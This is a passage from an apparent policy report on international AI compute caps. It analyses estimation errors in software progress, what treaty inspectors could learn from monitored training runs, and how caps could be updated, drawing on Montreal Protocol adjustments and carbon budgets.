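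Sudden breakthroughs are harder to account for. A breakthrough as large as the Transformer, which saved an estimated 7.2-fold in compute, would turn a median 10-fold year into a 72-fold one, more than the 50-fold gain the 90% cap allows for. The lognormal curve already gives a year that fast a 6% chance, but it spreads the gain evenly over the year, and MIRI's agreement raises the concern that a breakthrough could come with little warning.

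The effect of such a jump on the cap depends on the goal. If a 7.2-fold jump had a one-in-twenty chance of happening each year, a 90% confidence rule could be met without accounting for it. The average used to hold risk constant would rise by about 8%, and the parties would lower the cap a little, which seems the more sensible response to an unlikely event of known size. But if the event were the invention of superintelligence on a small cluster, no cut in the cap that anyone would accept could offset it.

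The last assumption is that the errors in $F(D,0)$ and in the rate are unrelated, but they often have the same source. In *A Rosetta Stone*, both depend on $k$, the capability that a proportional increase in compute buys. A low $k$ makes $D$ look further away and software progress look faster. With the Llama 2 family's $k$, a threshold one year ahead of the frontier needs 16 times more compute and software improves fourfold a year, so a run the size of today's largest could reach it after 2.0 years. With Llama 3.1's $k$, the figures are 98-fold, twentyfold and 1.5 years. Taking the distance from one family and the rate from the other would give either 0.9 or 3.3 years. Errors in $k$ therefore largely cancel, provided that the same people estimate both numbers by the same method.

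Other errors reinforce each other. If testers fail to bring out what small models can do, they will overestimate the compute needed for $D$ and may also underestimate how fast that amount is falling. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 in this direction would lower the 90% cap after two years from $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ to about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If the errors instead offset each other, a correlation of the same size would raise the cap to $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

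### What inspectors could learn from monitored runs

The uncertainty is large partly because a study needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, and public data rarely include all three.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would supply all three for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Under Article IV, the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, as well as the final version. Article XIII lets it require tests of any model from a declared run, to decide whether the limits on training, cluster size and research need revising. The body's officials would run the tests in its own facilities or on monitored clusters. Governments might see a summary, but they would not get access to models they had not trained. The paper also proposes that the body look for better ways of using old models,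 since a new prompting method could make an existing AI much better at some critical test.

In a simple model, the body measures the compute needed for a fixed capability once a year, with a typical error of a factor of two, and the requirement changes at a constant but unknown rate. The 90% margin for the following year is 6.3-fold at the first measurement. It falls to fivefold after one year, 3.6-fold after two and 2.5-fold after four, as the body learns the rate. If the rate instead changes unpredictably every year, past measurements don't help predict it and the margin stays at about sixfold.

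Even with monthly reviews, measurement error alone would require a margin of about 2.4. To get the margin below that, spending money on better tests would help more than holding extra reviews.

The monitored runs could badly underestimate software progress. Article IV allows them to use only techniques on an approved list, so they would show how much compute a capability needs with approved methods. A government with a better, secret method would presumably not use it in a run that Chinese and American inspectors were watching. If its researchers were one year ahead at the median rate, the true compute requirement would be a tenth of the measured one, and a fivefold margin would not cover the difference. Measured software progress could slow to almost nothing while the real rate stayed the same.

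Barnett warns that governments may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, which is a problem even if no such programmes exist, because rival governments can't be sure. His one encouraging point is that few people can advance the frontier, so a government that secretly recruited them might attract attention. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. Its draft provides for interviews with these researchers, checks on where they work and protection for whistleblowers. The parties can't derive an efficiency factor from this evidence, but they can use it to decide whether to add a margin for hidden methods.

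The monitored runs are also much smaller than a dangerous one would be. If $D$ needs $10^{28}$ FLOP, the largest legal run is 10,000 times smaller, and the body would have to extrapolate across that gap from runs spanning a factor of 100. It could measure how fast software improves much better than it could locate the threshold. A body freezing capability at the level of the best model trainable under the cap would avoid this problem, because its monitored runs would be at the right scale.

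### Automatic cuts and negotiated ones

Measurements don't help if the parties can't act on them in time. MIRI's draft schedules a review conference every three years. Over that period, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 1,000-fold at the median rate, or 125,000-fold if it fell 50-fold a year. The technical body would therefore have to lower the cap between conferences, and its cuts last only if Washington and Beijing both approve. MIRI sees that requirement as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it also lets either government keep an outdated cap in place.

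Domestic law offers a quicker procedure. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to update its FLOP thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. They suggest giving regulators this kind of power, with a panel of experts that meets regularly to revise the limits. But the Commission acts for member states that have already given it considerable authority, and the United States and China have not given any outside body comparable authority.

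The most developed international model is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals. Its members distinguish between an amendment, which changes the treaty, and an adjustment, which changes a number within it. The text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, allows two kinds of adjustment. One changes how much and how soon countries must cut a chemical. The other changes the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, the factor that converts a tonne of it into damage. The general rule for a falling cap makes a similar distinction between $K^*$, which the parties choose, and $F$, which somebody has to estimate.

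Members must try to agree by consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds vote is enough. Originally, that two-thirds also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. A compute treaty could adopt a version of the original rule, requiring votes that represented half the world's AI chips. In practice, no one could then outvote the United States.

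The University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes an adjustment binding on every member, normally six months after official notice is sent. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that the 1992 Copenhagen adjustments bound every member. A country that voted against a cut is therefore subject to it without any new ratification.

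Adjustments of this kind are too slow for AI. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that members agreed on the first cuts in London on 29 June 1990, based on the treaty's own scientific assessments, and that the cuts took effect on 7 March 1991. At the median rate, required compute would fall almost fivefold in those eight months, which is the whole margin for a recalibrated freeze. Members must also receive proposals six months before the meeting, so the shortest ordinary route from proposal to effect takes about a year, during which required compute would fall tenfold.

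An automatic rule avoids the delay. The parties could agree to lower the cap fiftyfold a year by default, about 28% a month, and let the technical body raise it when its tests showed slower progress. A stalled meeting would then leave the cap too low, rather than too high as under MIRI's procedure. Countries that wanted a higher limit would also have a reason to help with the measurements.

The drawback of an automatic rule is that nobody would decide whether the resulting limit made sense. If the formula used a capability index, a change to the index's test set could suddenly change the legal limit. An automatic rule does well on what Finke calls verifiability, because everyone can check the calculation, but he observes that greater verifiability generally means less accuracy.

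### Limits that state their own odds

Climate scientists already publish a limit in the form these formulas produce. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping global warming below a given temperature with a given probability. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) puts it at 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and 30 billion for an 83% chance. Requiring the higher chance shrinks the budget by a little over three quarters. Because each budget comes with a probability, readers can ask anyone who quotes the larger number why a 50% chance is acceptable.

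Scientists re-estimate the budget every year, and the revisions can raise or lower it. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) reports that the budget for an even chance fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020, in the UN climate panel's last full assessment, to 130 billion at the start of 2026. At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, emissions account for roughly two thirds of the drop, and revised estimates and methods account for the rest. In the latest year, human-caused warming rose less than expected, and the resulting upward revision offset another 42 billion tonnes of emissions, so Climate Change Tracker reports the same central estimate as a year earlier.

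Raising a compute cap for a similar reason would be hard to defend in public, even though it would be the correct result of a good measurement. The carbon budget faces little of that pressure because governments set their own emission targets and can ignore it. Under a compute treaty, the same revision would decide whether a company could start a training run.
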